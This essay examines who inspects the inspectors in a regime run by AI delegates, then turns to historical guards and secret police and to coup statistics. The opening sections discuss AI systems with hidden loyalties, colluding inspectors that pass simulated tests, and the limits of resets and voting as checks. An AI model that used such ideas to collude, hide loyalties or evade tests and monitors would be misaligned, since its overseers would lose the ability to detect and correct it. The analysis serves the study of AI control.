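# Who inspects the inspectors in a regime run by AI delegates

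## Who checks the systems that check the rest

A ruler appoints inspectors to find disloyalty or error among those who serve the state. But the inspectors may be disloyal or mistaken too, so each seems to need a further inspector, who needs another in turn. This is the regress of inspectors, an old problem that writers on artificial intelligence have met again in thinking about regimes that would govern mostly through machines. A regime here means a lasting government by one ruler or ruling group, human or AI. Its delegates are AI systems that carry out its work with some freedom of action. Its inspectors are the people, agencies or AI systems assigned to find disloyalty or error in others.

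Suppose a ruler has a thousand AI delegates that collect taxes, run ports, command drones and write software, and ten AI inspectors that each watch a hundred of them. Each inspector tests its delegates in staged situations, reads what it can of their internal computation, and returns any that seem unsafe to an earlier saved state that somebody tested and judged safe. Every month, all ten inspectors report that all is well. The ruler learns a great deal from these reports if every inspector is sound. But if one is corrupt, a hundred delegates go unwatched, and she cannot tell which hundred, because a corrupt inspector's report looks the same as an honest one.

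A ruler with ten AI inspectors could put a chief inspector over them. This takes only one more system and leaves her with one to worry about instead of ten, but everything now depends on that one. Each further level adds less, since it requires another system to check just one. However many levels she adds, nothing checks the system at the top.

An inspector can fail the ruler through negligence, changed goals, collusion or hidden loyalty. A negligent inspector might sample five delegates and certify a hundred. An inspector that starts out loyal can change its goals after long exposure to the delegates' reasoning. Collusion is an agreement, spoken or tacit, between inspector and inspected to hide something from the ruler, and it need not involve an elaborate plot. Hidden loyalty is allegiance to someone other than the declared master, built into the system or developed within it, and concealed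 from tests.

The differences between these failures matter because a remedy for one can be useless against another. In a planted test, the ruler stages a fault or an act of disloyalty to see whether the inspector reports it. This should expose negligence fairly quickly, but it may not expose a hidden loyalty, because a disloyal inspector can report every fault except those that serve its real master. Resetting the inspector to a saved copy undoes a change of goals if the copy predates the change, but it also restores any hidden loyalty the copy already had. Separating the parties is the usual remedy for collusion among people, but it is less clear what it achieves with two copies of one AI system, which might reach the same tacit understanding without communicating.

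### Juvenal's guards and Plato's

The Latin tag for this problem, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes* ("who will guard the guards themselves?"), comes from Juvenal's sixth satire, where the guards watch over wives and have nothing to do with government. Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, reads the line as expressing distrust twice. A husband cannot trust his wife, and guards don't solve the problem because he cannot trust them either.

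Some five hundred years before Juvenal, Plato gave one of his characters the opposite view. In the third book of the *Republic*, Socrates says that the city's guardians must keep off drink, and Glaucon agrees that "it would be absurd that a guardian should need a guard". Glaucon is making a passing remark about drink, but he assumes that guards can be people who need no watching, which Juvenal does not. A city would still have to work out how to make or choose such people, and how to know that it had succeeded. A ruler who designs her own inspectors may have more hope of doing this than any human city did.

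Hurwicz also describes the regress explicitly. First-level guardians watch the wives, second-level guardians watch the first, and so on without end, but the supply of guardians is finite. Having one guardian watch several others postpones the problem, though the capacity for guarding may still run out. Hurwicz thought Juvenal was too pessimistic, for reasons drawn from economics.

### Why a ruler would want AI delegates at all

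Human officials raise the same problem, so a ruler needs some other reason to replace them with AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, gives one. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, any of whom can refuse. The report describes their reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. AI systems could do their work and answer to only one person. After a coup, the new ruler could even discard the allies who helped her.

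Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make a related point about how regimes fall in *AGI and Lock-in*. In some coups and revolutions, a group whose support the regime needed, such as the army or the security forces, either led the attempt or didn't stop it when it could have. A regime that automates those functions with loyal AI systems removes that danger. It could then be overthrown only by a rebellion strong enough to defeat its united supporters, which would be implausible if the regime were sufficiently more powerful than the population.

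All of this depends on the word "loyal".

### A scheme for keeping AI systems loyal

The same paper contains the fullest proposal for how a regime might keep its delegates loyal. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution built from such systems could feasibly pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say much less about whether anyone will build one.

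The internal threat that the scheme addresses is drift in AI systems' goals. An AI system might keep its goals separate from everything else it knows, in which case learning would not change them. But humans, the only example of general intelligence we can study, seem to store their values as a jumble of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If AI systems do the same, new experience could change what they want. The scheme therefore takes power away from systems that have acted and learned for a long time and gives it to systems that have changed very little.

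At the top, the institution stores its goal as one or more minds. These could be software emulations of particular human brains, or AI systems trained to interpret the founding rules. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy, explains the situation and asks for a ruling. A fresh copy has had no time to drift, but the explanation might sway it. In important cases, the institution therefore starts several copies, gives each a different summary with the evidence in a different order, and has them debate the case. In the running example, these stored minds are the ruler or stand in for her. Error-correcting codes can preserve them, including any flaws in the originals, almost perfectly over very long periods.

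A hierarchy of supervision sits below the stored minds. A delegate need not know the whole goal, as long as it wants whatever the interpreters at the top would want. Its supervisor can check whether it predicts their rulings accurately and whether it intends to follow them. The supervisors are deliberately kept less knowledgeable than the systems they watch. A delegate that has spent a year designing weapons may have been changed by something it learned, so a copy that has spent far less time on the subject must approve each new design. Finnveden and colleagues grant that such a supervisor will often be unable to judge whether a step is good, but they think it could still block catastrophic ones. The arrangement treats the less experienced copy as more reliable, which is reasonable only if the system they both descend from was loyal.

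The next safeguard is resetting. Where a job needs little memory, the institution regularly returns the delegate to a well-tested state, so that it has less time to stray and testers need only study its behaviour over short stretches. A delegate that runs a port might return to its saved state every night. One that has spent three years negotiating with a neighbouring country would lose the memory that makes it useful, so in such cases the scheme relies on supervision and repeated testing. The weak point of resetting is the saved state itself, since "well-tested" means that some earlier inspector passed it.

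The tests are mostly simulations. Testers place a copy of the system in situations it may meet later, including high-stakes ones designed to bring out bad behaviour. One objection is that a clever system will notice the test and behave well. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the tested system will typically be no more capable than its testers, so the testers would notice any telltale flaw in the simulation and could remove it. This is a good reply when loyal testers examine a drifted delegate, but it fails when the testers are colluding with the system, because they know which clue to leave in. It also depends on the testers keeping up in ability. In discussing surveillance, Finnveden and colleagues concede that a loyal system may fail to understand what a much more capable one is doing, and suggest that the regime might have to ban all AI more capable than its own.

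Supervisors would also use transparency tools to examine the delegates' internals for, among other things, signs of doubt about the institution's founding principles. This method depends less than the simulations do on a suspect delegate's willingness to reveal itself. But in a fully automated regime, another AI system would still have to build the tools, run them and pass on the results.

Another check is voting, in which several copies of a system with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently and the majority decides. When there are too many possible answers to vote on, a few systems draft plans and the majority approves or rejects them. The paper compares this redundancy to the military rule that two operators must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. It presents voting as a remedy only for random drift and uncorrelated error. That limit is right, because ten copies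 that share a defect will vote the same way, which engineers call common-cause failure.

The step that bears most directly on the regress concerns the testers. Testing a delegate can expose the tester to the same information that changed the delegate, so the tester may drift too. The proposed remedy is an alarm that even a few unaffected testers can raise if they suspect what has happened. The institution then resets the delegate and the testers together. This is cleverer than another layer of supervision because a minority can trigger it from below. But it works only if some testers have escaped the change, whoever carries out the reset heeds them, and there is a saved state from before the trouble began.

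If the copies keep disagreeing, an institution that is worried enough can keep its systems away from whatever causes the disagreements. It could forbid some lines of philosophical inquiry and, in the extreme case, also halt technological progress so that it never faces a dilemma it had not considered in advance.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to. They also write that they lack arguments that "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". Both statements seem fair. But the scheme is meant to preserve loyalty, and nearly every step in it starts from a system that somebody has already found to be loyal. They treat establishing loyalty in the first place as a separate task, which they expect to be solvable with enough time and investment. This is partly because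 human-level systems would be enough, and partly because a dominant regime would have no less careful rivals to compete with and could spend a lot of time and money studying each system.

### A bad copy at the start

Forethought describes how that first system could go wrong without anybody noticing. The head of an AI company replaces staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and systems descended from it eventually fly a country's drones. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, combat robots end up surrounding the White House on the orders of the head of the government's own AI project. The army vets the systems it buys, but by then they may be trying hard to pass its tests. Outside auditors may have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to the system's internals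 and training data. If one developer is far enough ahead, it may be the only one with the expertise to vet its own product.

This was a forecast. Forethought judged that, as of April 2025, the deception developers could train into a model was basic and easy to discover, and that slipping a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would have been very difficult. Detection methods should also improve. For uses of AI with strong hacking abilities, where monitoring matters most, Forethought asks for "strong arguments for why the monitoring system itself can't be compromised", which again raises the question of who inspects the inspectors.

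### Ways to arrange inspectors, and places to stop

The ruler with ten inspectors can arrange them in several ways. In layered inspection, each level of inspectors checks the level below it, as the chief inspector checks the ten. In rotating inspection, the ruler often changes the inspectors or their assignments so that no lasting ties form. For example, each inspector might move to a different hundred delegates every month. In mutual inspection, the ten check one another as equals, with no top level. The scheme in *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly layered. Its resets partly serve the same purpose as rotation, since they erase ties that have begun to form, but they leave each inspector in the same position.

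None of these arrangements settles by itself where the checking stops. The main candidates are these (whether they all come down to trust that nobody has verified is in dispute):

- A root of trust, meaning a point where checking stops and the regime relies on something without a further check. It could be a saved copy, a piece of hardware, a chief inspector or the ruler's own judgement.
- A circle, in which the first inspector watches the last.
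- People outside the chain who have both the power and a reason of their own to step in, as voters have when an official turns out to be corrupt.
- A device whose working does not depend on anyone's loyalty. Forethought suggests a hard-coded remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, under human control and independent of the AI's own judgement.
- Rewards and penalties that make honest inspection the inspector's best choice.
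- Inspectors who would be honest with nobody watching, which is what Glaucon assumed.
- No end at all. The ruler accepts that some inspectors will fail and arranges matters so that she can survive the failure of any one of them.

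## Guards and secret police in six regimes

Human rulers have already tried most of these arrangements, using soldiers, eunuchs, policemen and party officials as inspectors. The six regimes described here span two thousand years, and each relied on a different design. Bodyguards are included with secret police because they also watch for disloyalty, and because they are armed and close to the ruler, nobody is better placed to betray him.

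### Rome's Praetorian Guard

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, made the Praetorian Guard his permanent escort in 27 BC. Its soldiers protected him and later also gathered intelligence and hunted conspirators. In 2 BC he put two prefects of equal rank over them. Cassius Dio, a senator who wrote a history of Rome in the early third century, has one of Augustus's advisers argue in a speech that a single commander would be dangerous and too many would cause confusion. Both prefects came from the class below the senators, so neither could easily hope to become emperor. Each could inspect the other and report him to the emperor, their only superior.

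The pairing of prefects soon lapsed. When Tiberius came to power in AD 14, the prefects were Seius Strabo and his son Sejanus, who were unlikely to inform on each other. Strabo soon left to govern Egypt, and Tiberius did not replace him. As sole prefect, Sejanus moved the guard's scattered cohorts into one walled camp at the edge of Rome. After Tiberius retired to Capri, Sejanus also controlled much of what the emperor heard.

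In October AD 31, Tiberius secretly appointed Macro to replace Sejanus as prefect of the guard. Macro sent the guardsmen back to their camp with a promise of money. The city's night watch, which Sejanus did not command, surrounded the Senate while an official read out a letter from Tiberius denouncing Sejanus. He died that day, and each guardsman received ten gold pieces for not defending him. Historians still argue about whether Sejanus was plotting against Tiberius, since the men who destroyed him had a strong motive to say he was.

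Having two guard prefects didn't protect Caligula. In January 41 Cassius Chaerea, a guard officer whom the emperor had often mocked, led the group that killed him. Other guardsmen found Caligula's uncle Claudius in the palace and made him emperor, and he paid them 150 gold pieces each. Domitian also had two prefects when he was assassinated in 96. Dio passes on a report that both knew of the plot and kept quiet. If that is true, the men who should have checked each other were colluding.

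The worst year was 193. The prefect Laetus had just helped murder the emperor Commodus and replace him with an elderly senator, Pertinax. Pertinax promised the guard money, then tried to restore its discipline. A few hundred guardsmen marched on the palace and killed him 87 days into his reign. The guard then took bids for the throne. Dio, who was in Rome at the time, describes Pertinax's father-in-law bidding from inside the camp and a rich senator, Didius Julianus, shouting his offers from outside the wall. Julianus won with an offer of 25,000 sesterces a man and ruled for nine weeks.

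Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, marched on Rome and ordered the guard to parade unarmed. He surrounded them with his own troops, dismissed every man and banned them from coming within a hundred miles of the city. He replaced them with soldiers from his legions and stationed another legion a day's march away. This is about as close as a human ruler has come to resetting his guard. It seems to have worked for Severus, who died of illness at York in 211.

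Replacing the guardsmen did not protect Severus's successors. The new men came from different places and had fought for Severus, but they held the same post, with the same weapons and access. In 217 the prefect Macrinus arranged the murder of Severus's son Caracalla and became emperor himself. The guard killed Elagabalus in 222, and in 238 it killed two joint emperors on the same day. Constantine abolished the guard in 312, after it had fought for his rival Maxentius. He demolished its camp and left the prefects as civilian administrators.

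Severus replaced the guardsmen but left their role unchanged. Augustus's pairing of prefects had a different weakness, because it covered only two men out of several thousand. The rest served in a single guard, which Sejanus gathered into one camp, and they all gained or lost together when an emperor offered or withheld money.

### The depots of Ming China

The Ming emperors, who ruled China from 1368 to 1644, built the purest layered system of the six. The first, the Hongwu Emperor, turned his bodyguards into a secret police called the Embroidered Uniform Guard. It could arrest, interrogate and punish anyone, including nobles and the emperor's relatives, without going through the courts, and only the emperor inspected it.

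His son, the Yongle Emperor, took the throne from a nephew in 1402 and had good reason to doubt the officials he inherited. He relied on the Embroidered Uniform Guard until 1416, when he executed its commander, Ji Gang, for plotting against him. Four years later he founded a second secret police force, the Eastern Depot, and put palace eunuchs in charge. The eunuchs spied on officials of every rank and on the Guard itself. They looked safer than soldiers because they had no sons to put on the throne and owed their position entirely to the emperor. But the Eastern Depot borrowed most of its agents from the Guard it was watching.

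In 1477 the Chenghua Emperor added a Western Depot under a young eunuch, Wang Zhi, with powers that overrode those of the Eastern Depot. Ministers protested so strongly that the emperor closed the Western Depot within months, but he soon reopened it. It lasted until the early 1480s, when Wang Zhi lost the emperor's favour. The head of the Eastern Depot was among those who informed against him.

The Ming system had the most layers of inspectors under the Zhengde Emperor, who took the throne in 1505 at thirteen. Eight eunuchs had served him since he was small, and officials called them the Eight Tigers. One of them, Liu Jin, became the most powerful man at court. Other Tigers ran the Eastern Depot and a revived Western Depot. Liu Jin then set up an Inner Depot under his own command, which could investigate both of those depots and the Embroidered Uniform Guard.

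The system formally had four layers of agencies, but each new layer concentrated power further, until Liu Jin could investigate everyone who might have investigated him. Only the emperor, a teenager who preferred hunting and entertainment to paperwork, could still check him.

Liu fell in 1510, after a prince in the north-west rebelled, citing Liu's abuses. Zhang Yong, another of the Eight Tigers and by now Liu's enemy, went with the army sent against the prince. An official on the same expedition persuaded Zhang to denounce Liu when they got back, and Zhang did so privately to the emperor after a banquet. Searchers then reported finding weapons in Liu's house, including fans that hid knives. The emperor had Liu executed and closed both the Inner and the Western Depots.

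We should be careful about treating the knives as evidence of treason, because Zhang Yong needed Liu Jin to be a traitor and not merely a thief. Zhang would probably have died if the emperor had not believed him. It seems clear that Zhang, a rival of similar standing, caught Liu when no layer of the hierarchy had. He could do so because he had his own way of reaching the emperor.

The Zhengde Emperor died in 1521 of an illness that followed a boating accident. No head of the Embroidered Uniform Guard or of a depot ever killed a Ming emperor or took his throne, although eunuchs helped generals restore a deposed emperor in 1457. Everybody else fared much worse under the system. In the 1620s the eunuch Wei Zhongxian used the Eastern Depot to terrorise officials under an emperor who took little interest in government. The next emperor dismissed him within months of taking the throne. The Eastern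 Depot survived until rebels brought down the dynasty.

### Stalin's police chiefs

Joseph Stalin's main inspectors were the officers of the NKVD, the Soviet interior ministry, which absorbed the secret police in 1934. They watched the party, the army and the population, and they guarded the leaders. The party watched them in turn. Nikolai Yezhov, who headed the party's control commission, supervised the NKVD's investigation into the murder of the Leningrad party chief Sergei Kirov, and complained about how the NKVD's head, Genrikh Yagoda, was handling it. In September 1936 Stalin replaced Yagoda with Yezhov, who then ran the agency he had been overseeing for the party.

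Stalin then replaced the heads of the NKVD by purging them. Yezhov purged Yagoda's men, and a court sentenced Yagoda to death in March 1938 after a show trial. Yezhov ran the Great Terror, in which the NKVD shot about 680,000 people in two years. In August 1938 Stalin gave Yezhov a new deputy Yezhov had not chosen, Lavrenty Beria. Beria took over in November and purged Yezhov's men, and Yezhov was dead by February 1940.

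One reason chiefs who could see this pattern didn't strike first is that Stalin shifted them to other posts before acting against them. He sent Yagoda to the ministry of communications, and he gave Yezhov the ministry of water transport as a second post while Beria took over his police. By the time they had most to fear, neither man still commanded anyone who could help him.

Removal also gave each new chief a strong motive to expose the last one, but it was nearly worthless as a way of finding out the truth. Yagoda confessed to implausible poisonings, and Yezhov confessed to spying for several foreign powers. At his closed trial, Yezhov withdrew his confession and said interrogators had beaten it out of him. He told the judges that he had purged 14,000 secret policemen and that his great fault was to have purged too few. A ruler who learns about each inspector from his successor will hear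 many accusations of treason, whether or not they are true.

Beria lasted longer than the others. After the war Stalin divided the security work and gave much of it to Viktor Abakumov, who was not Beria's man, and then had Abakumov arrested in 1951. A purge in Beria's home region of Georgia began soon afterwards, and many historians think Beria was next. But Stalin had a stroke at his country house on 1 March 1953. His guards were afraid to enter without a summons and did not find him until late in the evening, and doctors arrived only the next morning. His long-serving chief bodyguard and his physician were both in prison. Some people have suspected Beria of poisoning Stalin, but without good evidence.

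Stalin died on 5 March, and Beria at once took charge of a reunited police ministry. The other leaders had watched Beria work for fifteen years, and on 26 June they had him arrested at a meeting in the Kremlin. They used army officers because the regular guards answered to Beria. As with Sejanus, the decisive step was to find armed men whom the inspector did not command. A special court had Beria shot in December.

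Security chiefs remained a danger to Soviet leaders after Beria's fall. In 1964 the head of the KGB, the successor to Beria's service, helped the party leadership remove Nikita Khrushchev. In 1991 another KGB head led a failed attempt to depose Mikhail Gorbachev.

### South Korea, 1979

Park Chung Hee took power in South Korea in a coup in 1961 and founded the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) the same year. By 1979 it had 15,000 members and 300,000 informants, according to *Assassination of President Park Chung Hee* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1980). The Defense Security Command spied on the army for him, and the Presidential Security Service guarded him. None of the three controlled the others, and Park was their only common superior. In effect, he ran a system in which rival agencies inspected one another.

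Park also rotated the KCIA's directors, dismissing one in 1969 and another in 1973 and forcing out a third in 1976. The man dismissed in 1969 fled to the United States and testified about the agency to Congress. Breen's *Inner circle collapses* recounts how the KCIA later murdered him. Kim Jae-gyu, an old friend of Park's from the same town, was director at the time, so he knew very well what could happen to a former director.

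His rival was Cha Ji-cheol, who became chief bodyguard in 1974 after an attempt on Park's life in which Park's wife died. According to Breen, Cha built his command up to the size of an army division, with its own tanks and helicopters. More importantly, he took control of the president's schedule and moved the KCIA briefing, normally the first of the day, to the afternoon. When anti-government protests in Busan and Masan turned into riots in October 1979, Cha blamed Kim for being weak.

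On 26 October Cha kept Kim off the president's helicopter. That evening the three men had dinner at a KCIA safe house with Park's chief secretary and two young women. Park and Cha criticised Kim's handling of the riots. Kim went out, fetched a pistol and told two aides to deal with the bodyguards when they heard shots. He came back and killed Cha, then Park. His men shot the guards outside.

Kim had arranged for the army chief of staff to be waiting in a building about fifty metres away. The two left together by car. Kim wanted to go to KCIA headquarters, but the general insisted on army headquarters, and Kim gave way. Late that night the chief secretary, who had seen the shooting, told the general what had happened, and soldiers arrested Kim.

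The official account of Kim's motives came from Major-General Chun Doo-hwan, who headed the Defense Security Command and ran the investigation. According to Keesing's, Chun said Kim had formed the plan in June after a reprimand from Park, resented Cha, feared losing his job over the riots, and dreamed of becoming president. At his trial, Kim said he had acted to end a dictatorship and restore democracy.

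The dispute is back in court because the Seoul High Court ordered a retrial after finding that investigators had tortured Kim, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Court orders retrial of ex-spy chief who assassinated Park Chung Hee* (2025). OhmyNews' *검찰, 김재규 재심서 "항소 기각해달라"... 동생 "오빠 만나도 볼 낯 서도록"* covers the closing arguments of September 2026. The defence played a recording in which Kim denies that he wanted the presidency, and pointed out that he never mobilised his agency to seize power. Prosecutors replied that he had meant to declare martial law and set up a revolutionary committee, and asked the court to uphold the conviction. The verdict is due on 16 December 2026.

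Yang (2023), in *Kim Chae-gyu syndrome*, calls the analyses of Kim's motives inconclusive and thinks the truth probably lies between the two accounts. Kim was a moderate within the regime, and his feud with Cha was old and bitter. His gun jammed, and he had no serious plan for taking over the government. These signs of improvisation count against Chun's claim that Kim had been scheming for the presidency since June. They are weaker evidence about whether Kim acted on principle, since he could have done so without much planning.

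Whatever Kim's motive, the beneficiary was a third inspector, Chun, who commanded the agency that existed to protect the president from army coups. Chun used the investigation to arrest the army chief of staff that December, and by the following year he was ruling the country.

### Saddam Hussein's relatives

In June 1973 the head of Iraq's General Security, Nadhim Kazzar, tried to murder the president and take power. He failed, partly because the president's plane arrived late. Saddam Hussein, then the president's deputy and Kazzar's patron, became president in 1979 and made sure that no single agency could attempt the same thing.

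By the 1990s Saddam had General Security to watch the population, a separate intelligence service that also worked abroad, another for the army, and above them a Special Security Organization that watched the others and vetted senior officers. The armed forces had a similar structure. The Republican Guard was a counterweight, an armed force kept outside the regular army to oppose the army if it attempted a coup. A smaller Special Republican Guard held Baghdad in case the Republican Guard turned against him. Several rings of bodyguards surrounded Saddam himself.

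Saddam did not rely on layered inspection alone. He tended to fill posts near him with people from his home town of Tikrit, nearer ones with members of his tribe, and the nearest with close family. Two of his half-brothers ran the foreign intelligence service at different times. A cousin ran General Security, and in the 1990s Saddam's younger son, Qusay, supervised both the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard. Kinship was his root of trust, partly because relatives who had shared in his rule could expect to be targets of revenge if he fell.

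The outer rings held up well. In 1996, for example, Iraqi intelligence penetrated a CIA-backed plot among officers, and the regime executed many of those involved. The worst breach came from inside the family. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's cousin and son-in-law, had helped build the Special Security Organization before running the country's weapons programmes. In August 1995, after a bitter rivalry with Saddam's elder son, Uday, he fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, both Saddam's daughters. He told United Nations inspectors about the programmes and called for Saddam's overthrow. The brothers returned in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and their own relatives killed them within days.

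Kinship was a better guarantee of loyalty than office, but it failed when relatives had ambitions of their own. Saddam was overthrown by an American-led invasion in 2003, not by his inspectors, but his precautions against a coup made the invasion easier. He had kept most of his troops out of the capital, and commanders who consulted one another too freely risked being suspected of conspiracy.

### The Chinese Communist Party's inspection teams

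The Chinese Communist Party investigates its members for corruption and political disloyalty through the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection. The commission sends inspection teams to spend weeks or months in a province, ministry or state company and report to the centre. The party had found that team leaders who kept returning to the same places made friends there. So since 2013 it has picked each leader from a pool for one round only, and has varied the targets and which leader goes to each.

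This is a clearer case of rotating inspection than Stalin's, because inspectors who move on normally keep their careers and their lives. In 2025 the party completed inspections of every province, autonomous region and municipality, according to China Daily (2026).

Rotation did not settle who would inspect the inspectors. Party officials call corruption among inspectors "darkness under the lamp". In 2014 the commission set up an office to supervise and investigate discipline inspectors, including its own staff. 新华网's *中央纪委国家监委通报2026年上半年对纪检监察干部监督检查审查调查情况* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, gives the latest national figures, which cover January to June 2026. Discipline bodies received about 15,500 reports concerning inspectors. They opened cases against 1,685, punished 1,535 and sent 138 on for prosecution. Those punished included 59 at the level of a department head and 356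 at county level.

For scale, the same bodies punished 680,000 people of all kinds between January and September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *陸官場大清洗 前三季68萬人受處分、省部級及以上官員105人* (2026). Allowing for the longer period, inspectors made up roughly one in three hundred. This could mean that inspectors are unusually honest or that they go easy on their own profession. We can't tell which from these numbers, because they all come from discipline bodies reporting on discipline staff.

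Two cases show the limits of rotation. Dong Hong, a senior official on the central inspection teams, took more than 460 million yuan in bribes over two decades in various posts. Moving him didn't help because he kept his influence. Liu Yanping, the commission's resident inspector at the Ministry of State Security, was not rotated, and he belonged to the faction of Sun Lijun, a vice-minister of public security. The party caught Liu only after that faction had begun to collapse. Courts gave both men suspended death sentences, Dong in 2022 and Liu in 2023.

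The 2014 office is part of the commission it investigates. Its chief answers to the commission's leaders, who answer to the party leadership and ultimately to Xi Jinping. Xi has held power since 2012 and still does, and no inspector is publicly known to have moved against him. Discipline bodies punished 105 officials of provincial or ministerial rank in the first nine months of 2026, up from 41 in the same months of 2025. An outsider can't easily tell whether disloyalty and corruption grew, detection improved or Xi wanted more people removed.

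### Why inspectors turned

Fear of dismissal appears in the most damaging betrayals, and it is the cause that a ruler can most easily create himself. Chun gave it as one of Kim's motives. According to ancient writers, the prefect Macrinus learned that Caracalla was about to receive a prophecy naming Macrinus as the next emperor, and had Caracalla killed before Caracalla could kill him. Rotation adds to the fear because every inspector knows he will lose his post, and in a violent regime he may also lose his freedom or his life. Severus and Stalin reduced the danger by disarming people before frightening them. The Chinese party reduces it by ensuring that routine transfers do not harm the officials who are moved.

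Rivalry is harder to judge, because mutual inspection depends on it. Zhang Yong's hatred of Liu Jin protected the emperor, if Liu really was a threat, while Kim's hatred of Cha helped to kill Park. One difference is that Zhang could still speak to the emperor, whereas Cha had been cutting off Kim's access to Park for months. An inspector whom the ruler no longer hears gains nothing by reporting a rival. Hussein Kamel was in a similar position, since he could hardly expect Saddam to side with him against Uday. Any lesson from three cases is a guess, but they suggest that a ruler who uses rivals should never let one of them control access to him.

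Pay mattered mainly in Rome, where thousands of armed men could act together to demand money. The guard learned from Claudius's payment in 41 how much an accession was worth to a new emperor. Later emperors paid too, and in 193 the guard openly sold the throne. Money can also corrupt a single inspector, as it did Dong Hong, but a bribed inspector usually wants the ruler to stay in power so that the bribes continue.

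Succession poses a different danger, because an inspector may be loyal to only one ruler. When Stalin died, Beria commanded a huge police force and answered to nobody, and his colleagues couldn't tell what he meant to do with it. Claudius became emperor because the guard reached him before the Senate had agreed on what to do. Ming successions were safer, since the next emperor was usually known in advance and could dismiss his predecessor's favourites. These cases don't show whether an AI inspector could have any of these motives.

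### How often it happened

The rulers' own fates look less alarming than the stories do.

| Regime | Main design | Died in office undisturbed by inspectors | Killed or removed with inspectors' help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Paired prefects, then replacement of the whole guard | Augustus, Trajan, Hadrian, Marcus Aurelius, Severus and others | Caligula, Pertinax, Caracalla and others |
| Ming China | Layers of secret police | Hongwu, Yongle, Zhengde and most others | No emperor killed by the head of an agency |
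| Soviet Union | Rotation by removal | Stalin | Khrushchev |
| South Korea under Park | Mutual inspection among rivals | None | Park |
| Iraq under Saddam | Layers that ended in kin | None, since a foreign army removed him | None |
| Communist China since 2013 | Rotating teams and an internal office | Xi still in power | None |

Tiberius is missing because his case is doubtful. The Roman historian Tacitus says that Macro, the prefect who had replaced Sejanus, had the emperor smothered in AD 37.

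Even Rome's Praetorian Guard turned on emperors less often than its reputation suggests. In the 338 years it existed, guardsmen or their prefects had a hand in the deaths of about a dozen emperors, including several disputed cases, or roughly one every 28 years. The deaths were also clustered, and few people tell stories about the quiet periods between them. No emperor was murdered between Domitian in 96 and Commodus in 192. The guard did bully the elderly Nerva in 97, but Trajan, Hadrian, Antoninus Pius and Marcus Aurelius each ruled for about two decades with the same kind of guard.

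These six regimes are a poor sample because memorable cases overrepresent betrayal. Suppose that a hundred rulers each rely on a guard for twenty years, and that five of the guards turn on them. Someone who picks six memorable cases will probably pick most of those five, and a reader who sees only the six will think that guards usually betray their rulers, even though 95 of the 100 did not. To estimate the real rate, we would need to count many states over many years, including the uneventful ones.

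Foiled betrayals inflate the impression further. Yezhov's officers extracted Yagoda's confession, Beria's extracted Yezhov's, and Chun's extracted Kim's. Much of the record of what disloyal inspectors planned therefore comes from their successors, who needed them to be guilty. There is also some bias the other way, because an inspector who splits bribes with the people he inspects and retires with honors does not appear in these histories. But the fear in these histories is mostly that an inspector will kill the ruler, which corrupt inspectors of this kind seldom do.

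## Coup statistics from states that set one force to watch another

Political scientists have counted coups, which are much easier to date than bribes or false reports. The broadest count is in Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 authoritarian leaders lost office by unconstitutional means, and it is clear how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of those 303, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

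Svolik counts anyone in the ruler's inner circle, the government or the security apparatus as an insider, so the 205 include rulers whose inspectors did not betray them. Insiders removed most of the dictators who were forced out, but 68 percent is not the chance that a dictator will fall to insiders, because the count leaves out those who died naturally, lost an election or handed power to an heir. The count also misses some cases in which insiders mattered. Svolik describes the fall of Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 as a popular uprising, but it succeeded after the army refused to go on using force against the crowds.

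Svolik traces this to the lack of any independent authority that could make a dictator and his allies keep their agreements. The allies can restrain him only by threatening to remove him. A few dictators grow so strong that this threat stops working, and they tend to lose power in other ways. Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein. Most dictators never become that strong and need some other protection from the people around them, often a second armed force.

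### How De Bruin counted the counterweights

The political scientist Erica De Bruin has done the most detailed statistical work on whether such forces protect the ruler. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) introduced her State Security Forces dataset, which covers 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She built it from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources, according to *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin, 2021), an interview about her book. The dataset records who supervises each force, how the state staffs and equips it, and where it is deployed.

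A force counts as a counterweight only if it is outside the military's chain of command. Presidential guards, secret police, militarised police and civilian militias can all qualify. An elite regiment that takes its orders from the general staff does not, however much the president trusts it. A force's weapons and location help to show whether it could act against a coup, since an unarmed militia or a garrison far from the capital would be of little use.

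De Bruin collected new data because earlier datasets were inconsistent about which forces they included and covered too few places and years. Many earlier studies also focused on rulers who had counterweights and stayed in power, which is a poor way to find out whether the counterweights kept them there.

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) first reported that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who have counterweights. But it also found that these rulers do not face fewer attempts, and that creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

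To combine these findings in a hypothetical example, suppose a ruler faces a 5 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed (close to the real proportion). His yearly risk of overthrow is then 2.5 percent. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 30 percent and the chance of an attempt stays the same, his risk falls to 1.5 percent. But if the chance of an attempt rises to 9 percent in the guard's first year, his risk that year is 2.7 percent, slightly higher than with no guard. A guard could therefore reduce his risk over decades but increase it in the first year.

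### Why the second force fights

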